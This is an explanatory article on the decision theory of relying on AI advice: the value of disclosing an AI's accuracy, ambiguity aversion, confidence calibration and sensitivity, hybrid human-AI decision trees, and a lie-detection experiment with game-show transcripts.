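A large mistake about the AI's accuracy can be harmless. Someone with a hit rate (p_i) of 0.35 who thinks an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, when it is right 40 per cent of the time, is wrong by 55 points. They should switch at either accuracy, so disclosure is worth nothing to them. Disclosure helps only when p_i lies between the AI's believed and actual accuracy, so the gain can never exceed the mistake.

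Across a group, larger errors in belief about the AI's accuracy do make disclosure more valuable, because more people's hit rates fall between the believed accuracy and the true one. Suppose hit rates are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and everyone believes the AI is right 60 per cent of the time when it is right only half the time. Disclosure then helps only the quarter of the group with hit rates between 0.5 and 0.6, raising their accuracy by 5 points on average and the group's by 1.25 points. If everyone had believed the AI was right 70 per cent of the time, disclosure would help half the group, by 10 points on average. The group's accuracy would then rise by 5 points, so doubling the error in belief would make disclosure four times as valuable here.

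The people who benefit in this example are among the better judges in the group, because they were switching to an AI that was less accurate than they were. The weakest judges were also switching, but they were right to do so.

### What disclosure is worth in advance

This gain depends on p_a, so nobody can work it out until they know what disclosure would reveal. A person deciding whether to look up an AI's accuracy has to weigh the possibilities. Let P stand for the AI's accuracy as an uncertain quantity. If they look it up, they will be right with probability max(p_i, P), whatever P turns out to be, so their chance of being right as they see it now is E[max(p_i, P)]. If they don't, they must choose on the average of their beliefs, E[P], which gives them max(p_i, E[P]). The value of disclosure in advance is

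E[max(p_i, P)] − max(p_i, E[P]).

Suppose a person with a hit rate of 0.35 thinks that the AI's accuracy is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The average is 0.4, so without disclosure they switch and expect to be right 40 per cent of the time. With disclosure, they stay in the first case and switch in the other two, and expect to be right

(0.35 + 0.40 + 0.60)/3 = 0.45

of the time. Disclosure is worth 0.05, or 15 cents a question with a $3 prize. All of this comes from the one case in three where the AI is worse than they are and disclosure saves them 15 points. Since one figure serves for every question of the same kind, looking it up would be worth $15 over 100 questions.

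The value of disclosure is never negative. This follows from a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct given the evidence they use. Good showed that a person with coherent preferences never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

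The next table applies the proof to the example. Each entry is one third, the probability of each finding, times the person's chance of being right if they make that choice after that finding.

| | AI's accuracy is 0.2 | AI's accuracy is 0.4 | AI's accuracy is 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| Switch | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| Better of the two | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.45 |

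An uninformed person has to choose a single row, so the best total they can get is 0.40. An informed person can take the larger entry in each column, so their total is at least as large, and it is larger unless one choice is best after every finding.

The same theorem had several earlier versions. Frank Ramsey proved one in a note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and L. J. Savage published another in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, whose two arguments from 1931 match the two measures of value used here. In the first, she assumes that a person's probabilities equal the actual frequencies of events, and argues that more evidence never lowers what the person actually earns. In the second, she drops this assumption and considers only what the person expects to earn, given their degrees of belief.

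Those two measures can differ widely when someone is confident but wrong about the AI's accuracy. A person with a hit rate of 0.35 who thinks the AI's accuracy is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 would switch in all three cases, so they would see no value in disclosure and would not spend any time looking for the figure. If the AI is in fact right 20 per cent of the time, knowing the figure would lead them to keep their own answer and raise their chance of being right by 15 percentage points.

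Keeping the same three possible accuracies but varying the hit rate shows who would want to know.

| Own hit rate | Right without disclosure | Right with disclosure | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 0.30 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 3.3 points |
| 0.35 | 40.0% | 45.0% | 5.0 points |
| 0.40 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 6.7 points |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 3.3 points |
| 0.60 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |

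Disclosing the AI's accuracy is worth most to the person with a hit rate of 0.4, who expects to do equally well with their own answer or the AI's. For any set of beliefs about the AI, disclosure is worth most when the person's hit rate equals the average belief about its accuracy. As the hit rate moves away from that average in either direction, one choice becomes safer and the disclosed figure is less likely to change it.

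The person, whose hit rate is 0.35, would get the full value of disclosure from learning only whether the AI is more accurate than they are. Learning only whether its accuracy is 0.6 would be worth less, about 3.3 points. If they learned that it wasn't, the remaining possibilities would average 0.3, so they would keep their own answer and miss the small benefit of switching to an AI whose accuracy is 0.4. The advantage of an exact figure is that people with different hit rates can all use it.

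### Why only the average belief matters for the choice

Under expected utility theory, a person's uncertainty about the AI's accuracy affects a single choice only through E[P], the average of the possible accuracies weighted by their probabilities. This average is the chance that the AI's next answer is right. If accuracies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, the chance is 0.4, the same as if the person were certain that the accuracy was 0.4. It is also 0.4 if accuracies of 0 and 0.8 are equally likely. In all three cases, a person whose own hit rate is 0.35 should switch.

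The spread does affect the value of disclosure. For this person, disclosure is worth nothing if they are certain the AI's accuracy is 0.4, 5 points if they think 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, and 17.5 points if they think 0 and 0.8 are equally likely. So one person can gain far more than another from learning the AI's accuracy, even if both would make the same choice for the same reason without it.

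The spread of possible accuracies can also affect the choice if several answers earn money. Suppose five questions each pay a prize, and an AI is equally likely to be right never or 80 per cent of the time. Someone who switches on all five will probably win either nothing or about four prizes. A cautious person whose utility is the square root of the number of prizes would get an expected utility of 0.99 from always switching and 1.21 from always staying, so they should stay, even though switching wins more prizes on average. Experimenters can avoid this by paying for one question chosen at random, as Bhattacharya and colleagues did, because the prize then depends on a single answer and only the AI's average accuracy matters.

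### When people dislike unknown odds

Under expected utility theory, people treat an unknown chance that averages 0.55 like a known chance of 0.55, but many people treat the two differently. In one thought experiment, an urn contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and a second urn contains 100 balls that are black or red in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn.

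No probability fits these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from the first urn than from the second must think the chance of black in the second is below one half. By the same reasoning, they must think the chance of red in the second is below one half too, but the two chances have to add up to one.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose like this deliberately. Savage's axioms are conditions for rational preference, and a person who meets them acts as if maximising expected utility with definite probabilities. In Ellsberg's account, people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't actually expect the worst. Economists now call this ambiguity aversion. An AI of undisclosed accuracy is like the second urn, and a person's own answer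 is like the first if they know their hit rate.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) gave the best-known formal version. A person with too little information to settle on one probability keeps a set of them, works out each option's expected utility under every probability in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people who satisfy a short list of axioms choose as if they followed this rule. The main departure from standard theory is a weaker independence axiom. It requires the preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option, but only if that third option has the same value whatever happens.

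Suppose a person has a hit rate of 0.5 and thinks the AI's accuracy could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. If they treat every value in that range as equally likely, the average is 0.55 and they switch to the AI's answer. If they follow the worst-case rule, they assume an accuracy of 0.3 and keep their own answer. Under that rule, they wouldn't switch until they could rule out every accuracy below 0.5.

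This is very cautious, and Ellsberg proposed a milder rule, which averages the best estimate and the worst case, with a weight ρ on the best estimate that reflects how much the person trusts it. Here the AI's answer is worth

ρ × 0.55 + (1 − ρ) × 0.30 = 0.30 + 0.25ρ,

which exceeds 0.5 only if ρ is above 0.8. So even a person who puts three-quarters of the weight on their best estimate would keep their own answer.

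Ambiguity aversion and a low opinion of the AI both make people keep their own answers, so it is hard to tell them apart from choices alone. Disclosing the AI's accuracy can separate them. If people's best estimate was already 0.55 and they are told that the accuracy is 0.55, their choices should not change under expected utility theory. But an ambiguity-averse person with a hit rate of 0.5 should start switching, because the disclosure removes the uncertainty that deterred them.

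Ambiguity aversion also changes what disclosure is worth. If every accuracy from 0.3 to 0.8 is equally likely, a person who knows the AI's accuracy will be right 59 per cent of the time on average. Without disclosure, the expected-utility maximiser switches to the AI and is right 55 per cent of the time, so disclosure adds 4 percentage points. The person who decides by the worst case keeps their own answer and is right 50 per cent of the time, so disclosure adds 9. Yet by their own rule they would pay nothing for it, because in the worst case the AI is no better than they are and they would keep their own answer anyway.

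Good's theorem assumes that people have definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for them, so they can have reason to avoid free evidence. Exact disclosure avoids this problem in this model because, whatever the AI's accuracy turns out to be, a person who knows it and their own hit rate does at least as well as they would by always staying or always switching. Disclosure therefore cannot make the worst case worse. This is not guaranteed if the evidence leaves some of the ambiguity in place. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) also cites more reassuring results, including Li and Zhou's finding that more information is still better for almost all uncertainty-averse people if they can commit to a plan beforehand.

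### When disclosure does harm

So far people have known their own hit rate. If they don't, telling them the truth about the AI can make them worse off.

Suppose a person is right 35 per cent of the time but believes they are right 60 per cent of the time, and believes an AI is right 65 per cent of the time when it is actually right 50 per cent of the time. Without disclosure, they compare 65 with 60, switch to the AI's answer, and are right 50 per cent of the time. If they are told the AI's true accuracy, they compare 50 with 60, keep their own answer, and are right 35 per cent of the time. Disclosure therefore lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points and their earnings by an average of 45 cents a question.

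They had overrated both themselves and the AI, and overrating the AI was making up for overrating themselves. Disclosure corrected only their view of the AI. Overconfidence on this scale is realistic, since participants in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment were right about 35 per cent of the time but put their chances at about 60 per cent.

The person would not notice the harm. They believe they are right 60 per cent of the time if they stay and only 50 per cent if they switch, so they think disclosure has raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Whitmeyer distinguishes the value of information judged by the person's own beliefs from its value judged by the correct probabilities. Information always looks at least as good as none to the person receiving it, but if their beliefs are mistaken, it can leave them worse off than if they had learned nothing.

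Whitmeyer's example involves a different mistake, overreaction to news. A person can play safe for a payoff of 0, or take a gamble that pays 20 in a good state and loses 30 in a bad one. The two states are equally likely at first, and the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the good state is above 3/5. A signal then either rules out the good state or raises its chance to 9/16. Since 9/16 is below 3/5, the person should play safe whatever the signal, but someone who overreacts and puts the chance at 5/8 takes the gamble. Seeing the signal lowers their average payoff by about 1.67. The person with the AI takes the disclosed figure at face value but compares it with a mistaken estimate of their own accuracy.

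The harm from disclosure depends on the AI's true accuracy. Only that accuracy varies in the table, while this person's hit rate stays at 0.35, their stated confidence at 0.6 and the AI accuracy they expect at 0.65.

| AI accuracy | Right without disclosure | Choice after disclosure | Right with disclosure | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | Stay | 35% | +15 points |
| 0.30 | 30% | Stay | 35% | +5 points |
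| 0.40 | 40% | Stay | 35% | −5 points |
| 0.50 | 50% | Stay | 35% | −15 points |
| 0.55 | 55% | Stay | 35% | −20 points |
| 0.70 | 70% | Switch | 70% | None |

Disclosing a bad AI's accuracy helps even this overconfident person, because the AI is less accurate than they are and less accurate than they think they are. Disclosure hurts when the AI is more accurate than the person but less accurate than the person believes themselves to be. Within that range, the more accurate the AI is, the more the person loses by learning its accuracy.

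In general, disclosing the AI's accuracy does harm when it changes a person's choice and that accuracy lies between their hit rate and their stated confidence. This can happen to underconfident people too. Someone might be right 80 per cent of the time but think they are right only 55 per cent of the time. If they expect the AI to be right 50 per cent of the time, they keep their own answer. If they learn that it is actually right 65 per cent of the time, they switch, and their accuracy falls by 15 points, to 65 per cent.

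Bhattacharya and colleagues' prediction that disclosure never lowers a person's accuracy therefore depends on the assumption that people know their own hit rate. The prediction would hold again if people were told their own hit rate as well as the AI's. In the first example, a person who knew both figures would compare 50 with 35, switch to the AI, and still be right half the time. Telling them only their own hit rate would also have been safe in that example, but in other cases it can lower their accuracy. For example, the same person, who is right 35 per cent of the time but believes it is 60, might expect 50 per cent from an AI that is right only 20 per cent of the time. With no disclosure, they would keep their own answer. If they learned their own hit rate but not the AI's, they would switch, and their accuracy would fall from 35 to 20 per cent.

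## Deciding case by case instead of by average accuracy

Suppose that half of all questions are easy and half are hard. A person is right on 90 per cent of the easy questions and 30 per cent of the hard ones, while an AI is right on 70 per cent of the easy ones and 80 per cent of the hard ones. Overall, the person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, so someone who knows only these averages should always switch. Someone who can tell which questions are hard can do better by switching only on those.

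| Policy | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Always switch | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Stay on easy questions, switch on hard ones | 90% | 80% | 85% |

With a $3 prize, the extra ten points are worth 30 cents a question.

The case-by-case rule is to switch when the AI's answer is more likely to be right than one's own, given everything visible on this question. That includes the question itself, both answers, how sure the person feels, and any confidence figure or explanation that comes with the AI's answer. If s stands for all of this, the person should switch when

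P(AI right | s) > P(own answer right | s).

The rule for averages is the special case in which a person sees nothing that distinguishes one question from another. A person who applies the case-by-case rule correctly does at least as well on average as the better of the two sources, for the same reason that free evidence never lowers an expected payoff.

Telling the two kinds of question apart is useful only if the better source differs between them. If the AI were right on 95 per cent of the easy questions, the person should switch to the AI's answer on both kinds and would gain nothing from sorting them.

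The person also has to sort the questions fairly well. Suppose they classify a share g of each kind correctly, keep their own answer on the questions that look easy, and switch on the rest. They are then right with probability 0.5 + 0.35g, which exceeds the 0.75 from always switching only if g is above about 0.71. A person who sorts 60 per cent of questions correctly would be right 71 per cent of the time, and would do better to always switch.

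### Why comparing confidence can fail

Following whichever source is more confident can fail even when both sources are calibrated. Suppose an AI and a person, both calibrated, rate the same 100 statements. The AI rates each statement as 70 per cent likely to be true, and 70 of them are. The person rates 60 of the statements as 90 per cent likely to be true, and 54 of these are. The person rates the other 40 as 40 per cent likely to be true, and 16 of these are. On those 40, the AI is more confident in "true" (70 per cent) than the person is in "false" (60 per cent), but "false" is the correct answer for 24 of them.

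On those last 40 statements, the person answers "false" with 60 per cent confidence and the AI answers "true" with 70 per cent confidence. The person is right 24 times and the AI 16 times. Another 100 statements are the same except that the person and the AI swap roles. Across all 200 statements, each of them is right on 148, or 74 per cent, but someone who always follows the more confident source is right on only 140, or 70 per cent.

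The AI's rating of 70 per cent is correct on average over all the statements that receive it, but only 40 per cent of those on which the person disagrees with the AI are true. Peng and colleagues trace their impossibility result to this problem, and point out that even a rating of 95 per cent may be badly off once one considers the other party's prediction. They find that other methods of combining predictions can succeed if the sources make independent errors, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI, or if someone has data on how both performed on the same questions. An ordinary user might collect such data by recording who turned out to be right in past disagreements, separately for each kind of question.

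### Switching too often and switching on the wrong questions

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Under this definition, the best possible choice can still count as a mistake. If errors are independent and each question has two options, the AI in the opening example is right in 90 per cent of disagreements on hard questions. The person should switch to the AI's answer in all of these disagreements, but one switch in ten would count as over-reliance.

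Guo and colleagues object that this definition does not distinguish between having a wrong idea of how often the AI is right and failing to recognise the questions on which it is the better source. Their framework separates these two problems. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they take the AI's answer. The baseline, as before, is the score from always following the better source. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best choice on every question given the information available. In the example, if the decision-maker can see only the type of question, the baseline is 75 per cent and the benchmark is 85.

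Guo and colleagues then calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who must switch exactly as often as the real person but can choose the best questions to switch on. The gap between the benchmark and this restricted score is the *reliance loss*, which comes from switching too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted score and the person's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from switching on the wrong questions.

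In the example, the person and the AI disagree on 34 per cent of easy questions and 62 per cent of hard ones. A person who switches only on hard questions therefore switches in about 65 per cent of disagreements.

| What the person does when the answers differ | Share switched | Score | Best score at that share | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on hard questions only | 65% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 | 0 |
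| Switches on a random 65% | 65% | 69.7% | 85.0% | 0 | 15.3 points |
| Switches on a random 50% | 50% | 67.5% | 79.4% | 5.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Always switches | 100% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points | 0 |
| Never switches | 0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 25.0 points | 0 |

The person in the second row switches exactly as often as they should but still scores lower than someone who always switches. To compare different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark, which is ten points here.

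Researchers applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and those with AI advice scored below the AI alone. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the human answers, so the task was a poor test of whether people and AI can complement each other.

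A 2021 experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People who received the AI's advice did better than both the AI alone and unaided people, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal, Wu and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would not have helped much.

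In the last experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

The estimated discrimination losses are probably too high. Almost every case in these experiments was different, so Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark as if the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen the recorded outcomes, and no real person could score that well. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. The framework also doesn't show whether people chose the wrong questions because they misjudged the AI or themselves.

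### When a less accurate AI helps more

People can better tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones if it gives them information about each answer, such as a confidence figure. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) studies AI's *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

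Sensitivity is different from calibration. An AI that is right 66 per cent of the time and reports 66 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be right. Developers can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the figures, but improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

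The *switch-point* is the level of AI confidence at which the AI's answer is as likely to be right as the person's own. The person should switch to the AI's answer when its confidence is above this level and keep their own when it is below. Suppose that an overconfident AI is right 55 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence, and more often when it reports higher confidence. Someone who is also right 55 per cent of the time should then switch only when the AI reports more than 80 per cent confidence.

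An extreme case shows why accuracy isn't everything. Take a person with a hit rate of 0.55 and an AI that is right 66 per cent of the time but whose confidence is uninformative. The best they can do is always switch, for a score of 66 per cent. Now replace it with an AI that is right only 55 per cent of the time but whose confidence is always high when it is right and low when it is wrong. The person takes the confident answers, which are all right, and uses their own on the remaining 45 per cent of questions. If they are as good at those as at any others, their score is

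0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.80.

For the cases in between, Li and Steyvers assume that the AI's confidence, measured in log-odds, follows a normal distribution with a higher mean for right answers than for wrong ones. Let d be the distance between the two means in standard deviations. A person with a constant hit rate who uses the switch-point is then right with probability

p_i · [p_a · Φ(r) + (1 − p_a) · Φ(r + d)] + p_a · [1 − Φ(r)],

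where r = [logit(p_i) − logit(p_a)]/d − d/2, logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch-point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first term therefore covers the questions on which the person stays, and the second covers the right answers they take from the AI.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of moving dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. The researchers assigned each person to one of five AI assistants for 100 trials. In each trial, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. The table compares the average final scores with the formula's result for someone with a hit rate of 0.55, the participants' average before advice.

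| AI accuracy | Sensitivity | Formula's prediction | Participants' final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

People with the least accurate assistant did better than people with three of the four more accurate ones, and the differences were statistically significant. They did as well as people with the fourth, which was equally sensitive and 11 points more accurate, although the formula favours the fourth. With only 21 to 23 people per assistant, that tie may be due to chance.

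The conditions were favourable because participants saw the correct answer after every trial and could learn what the AI's confidence meant. Chatbot users rarely get such regular feedback. The formula also assumes that the person is equally accurate whether the AI's confidence is high or low. If the same questions are hard for both, low AI confidence leads the person to use their own answer when it is least reliable. A person who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters for them.

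Accuracy and sensitivity also tend to go together. Li and Steyvers tested 102 versions of open language models from 2024 or earlier on reading comprehension and found a correlation of 0.84 between the two. Some versions of Meta's Llama model were exceptions, with low accuracy and high sensitivity.

### Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's

A calibrated confidence figure can mislead a person who combines it with their own impression. Suppose an AI reports a 60 per cent chance that a card drawn from either of two equally common piles is red. One pile is 80 per cent red and the other is 40 per cent red, so the figure is right on average. The person sees a misleading sample from each pile, which makes the redder pile look 50 per cent red and the other look 70 per cent red.

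The best policy is to guess red for the redder pile and black for the other, which is right 70 per cent of the time. But a sensible person becomes more willing to guess red as the evidence for red appears to grow. The AI's figure is the same for both piles, so if this person guesses red for the pile that looks half red, they will also guess red for the one that looks redder, and be right 60 per cent of the time. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) calls such cases failures of alignment between the AI's confidence and the person's. The two are aligned if the true chance of red never falls when both rise or stay the same. The paper proves that, with alignment, a person can use confidence sensibly and still make the best decisions.

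*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a card game experiment with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could revise their guess. A right answer gained them a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong answer lost them one. Three groups had the same calibrated AI but saw different samples. The researchers skewed one group's samples so that the share of red cards looked closer to the AI's confidence than it really was, which produced poor alignment. They skewed another group's samples the other way and did not skew the third group's.

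A guess counted as right if it named the colour that was more common in the pile. People in the two better-aligned groups corrected wrong initial guesses more often, by 16 and 15 percentage points, but kept right ones slightly less often, by one and two points.

These differences are hard to attribute to alignment alone, because the groups saw different cards. In the poorly aligned group, the sample pulled people towards the AI's figure, so the AI had fewer chances to contradict a mistaken guess. A fourth group, whose samples were skewed in the same way, provides a cleaner comparison. For this group, the researchers used data from 302 other participants to adjust the AI's figures to be approximately right at each level of human confidence. This reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. People did about two points better whether their first guess was right or wrong, although the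 evidence was weak for wrong first guesses. Realigning the AI's confidence seems to help, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

### Keeping the two judgements independent

All of these methods leave one person to decide between their own answer and the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

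In the earlier example with two options and independent errors, a person with a hit rate of 0.7 and an AI with an accuracy of 0.8 are both right on 56 per cent of questions and disagree on 38 per cent. A tie-breaker who has the same hit rate and also errs independently is right on 70 per cent of those disagreements, so the tree scores

0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.826.

Always switching scores 0.80.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks were diagnosing skin cancer (two datasets), finding lesions in colonoscopies (one dataset of experts and one of non-experts), judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, detecting fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos and false headlines, and predicting who would reoffend. The researchers did not run the tree live. They paired up the recorded answers of people who had worked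 without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations of the AI's answers, in 16 versions. The tree did clearly better than the people in 11 of these versions, about the same in two, and worse in three, all of which used the hotel-review task.

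The advantage comes from how each method resolves disagreements. The first two columns of results below are Berger and colleagues' estimates across the ten datasets, and the last column adds always switching for comparison.

| When the person and the AI disagree | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Tie-breaker is right | Always switching is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% | 100% |
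| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% | 0% |
| Right answers, as a share of all cases | | 17.5% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Advised people mostly kept their own answers. They accepted 34 per cent of the good advice that contradicted them and 20 per cent of the bad, so they could tell the two apart only a little. The tie-breakers were much worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes but much better at confirming its right answers, which outnumbered the mistakes.

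As the last column shows, on these averages a person who always switched would have got as many right answers from the disagreements as the tree, without a second person. The tree's advantage over ordinary advice therefore largely reflects how far advised people under-relied on the AI. Whether the tree beats always switching depends on the task. In the book-review data, people were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent, so always switching would have lowered their accuracy. In the hotel-review data, people were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent. If errors are independent, the tree would score only about 69 per cent there, because its tie-breakers are almost guessing.

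The tree also takes more work, since 22 per cent of book-review cases and 49 per cent of hotel-review cases needed a tie-breaker. In the five datasets that recorded the same people with and without AI advice, people did between one and three points worse in the tree than with AI advice if the tie-breaker was weak, and between six and 17 points better if the tie-breaker was strong. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff, such as experienced doctors, for the disagreements. The tree also suits organisations that must have a person approve every decision, because at least one person has independently reached each final answer.

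### Advice that is worse than chance

The answers of an AI that is right less often than chance still carry information, although a person who does at least as well as chance should never choose its answer over their own. Suppose an AI picks the genuine contestant on the game show 20 per cent of the time. In the other 80 per cent of cases, the genuine contestant is one of the two it did not pick. Someone who knows nothing about the contestants can therefore pick one of those two at random and be right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a blind guess.

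*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) uses a model of this kind to combine answers from many online workers. A worker with accuracy w chooses each of the L − 1 wrong options with probability (1 − w)/(L − 1), which is 0.4 when w = 0.2 and L = 3. In the paper's general form of weighted voting, weights can be negative, so a vote from someone who is usually wrong can count against the option they chose.

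A person who already has an answer can use the AI in the same way. Suppose their hit rate is 0.35, and that their errors and the AI's are independent and fall equally on the two impostors. They should keep their answer unless the AI picks the same contestant, in which case they should switch to one of the other two. This would raise their accuracy from 35 to 41 per cent, a gain of 18 cents a question. Under these assumptions, anyone with a hit rate below 0.5 should abandon an answer that this AI also picks.

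In the switching model, access to the same AI has zero value because the person can't reject an answer that they and the AI both gave. Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants faced the same restriction, so even someone who fully understood what 20 per cent accuracy meant could do no better than ignore the AI.

With only two options, the effect is larger. An AI that is right 20 per cent of the time on true-or-false questions is as useful as one that is right 80 per cent, because the person can answer the opposite of what it says. When the two answers differ, the person does this by keeping their own answer. When they match, the person would have to reverse an answer that both gave, which the model also rules out.

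*I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) distinguishes unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to get things wrong, and argues that the two call for very different responses. A source that guesses at random is unreliable and provides no information. An AI that is right 20 per cent of the time with three options does worse than chance, so it is anti-reliable. *how i learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company* accepts that anti-reliable people would be informative, but argues that they are extremely rare.

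Anti-reliable AI systems are probably also rare. Bhattacharya and colleagues made theirs by selecting transcripts that a GPT-4 system had mostly misjudged. Across all 132 transcripts, the system was right 56 per cent of the time. Wrongly treating an AI as anti-reliable can make a person less accurate. If the person with a hit rate of 0.35 dropped every answer they shared with an AI that was right 56 per cent of the time, they would be right on only 23 per cent of transcripts.

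## An experiment that tests the model on lie detection

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the model on 545 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read five game-show transcripts, guessed who the genuine contestant was in each, and then chose between that guess and an AI's. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the participant. About half of the participants learned this number before choosing, which made six groups of 89 to 94 people.

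### The transcripts and the AI

The researchers transcribed 195 sessions from the first season of *To Tell the Truth* and kept 132 of them. On the show, four judges questioned the contestants, voted, and explained their votes. The researchers dropped sessions in which the judges' reasons were unclear or most of the judges had relied on something a reader could not see or hear, such as a contestant's tan or accent.

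Each transcript opens with a sworn statement by the genuine contestant, followed by an average of 12 to 15 questions and answers. In one transcript, an army captain says he has climbed the highest point on five continents. The three men who claim to be him give the height of Mount Whitney, in California, as 14,496, 14,400 and 20,000 feet. Even the genuine contestant had a reason to look like a liar, because the three contestants shared $250 for every judge who voted for an impostor.

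*To Tell The Truth* (Hazra and Majumder, 2023) describes the system behind the AI's guesses, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. The model first marked the contestants' answers for vagueness, overconfidence, half-truths and contradictions with the sworn statement, then used these marks to pick a contestant. In a test on 150 games, the system was right 39.3 per cent of the time, compared with 34.7 per cent for GPT-4 without the marks and 41.3 per cent for the show's judges. On the 132 transcripts for the experiment, the system was right 56 per cent of the time and the judges about 44 per cent.

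GPT-4 is long out of date, so these scores don't show how well an AI would do on the show today. But lie detection in general may not have improved much. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 models that classify statements as true or false from their wording. Their average accuracy was 74.4 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Large language models did no better than older methods, though only 12 of the reports it covered had tested them.

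The age of the system matters little for a test of how people choose, because the researchers used the same software for all three advisors and set each one's accuracy by selecting transcripts. For the 20 per cent advisor, they drew one transcript at random from the 74 that the system had judged correctly and four from the 58 that it had misjudged. The 40 per cent advisor had two correctly judged transcripts and three misjudged ones, and the 60 per cent advisor had three correctly judged and two misjudged.

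### Procedure and payments

Participants first made a guess for each of the five transcripts, without knowing that an AI would be involved. After each guess they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and they later rated how difficult each transcript was. The researchers then told them that an AI had read the same five transcripts. They also told the disclosed groups how many the AI had got right, for instance one in five, or 20 per cent. Participants then saw the AI's guess beside their own, one transcript at a time, and submitted one of the two. They received no feedback on their guesses until the end.

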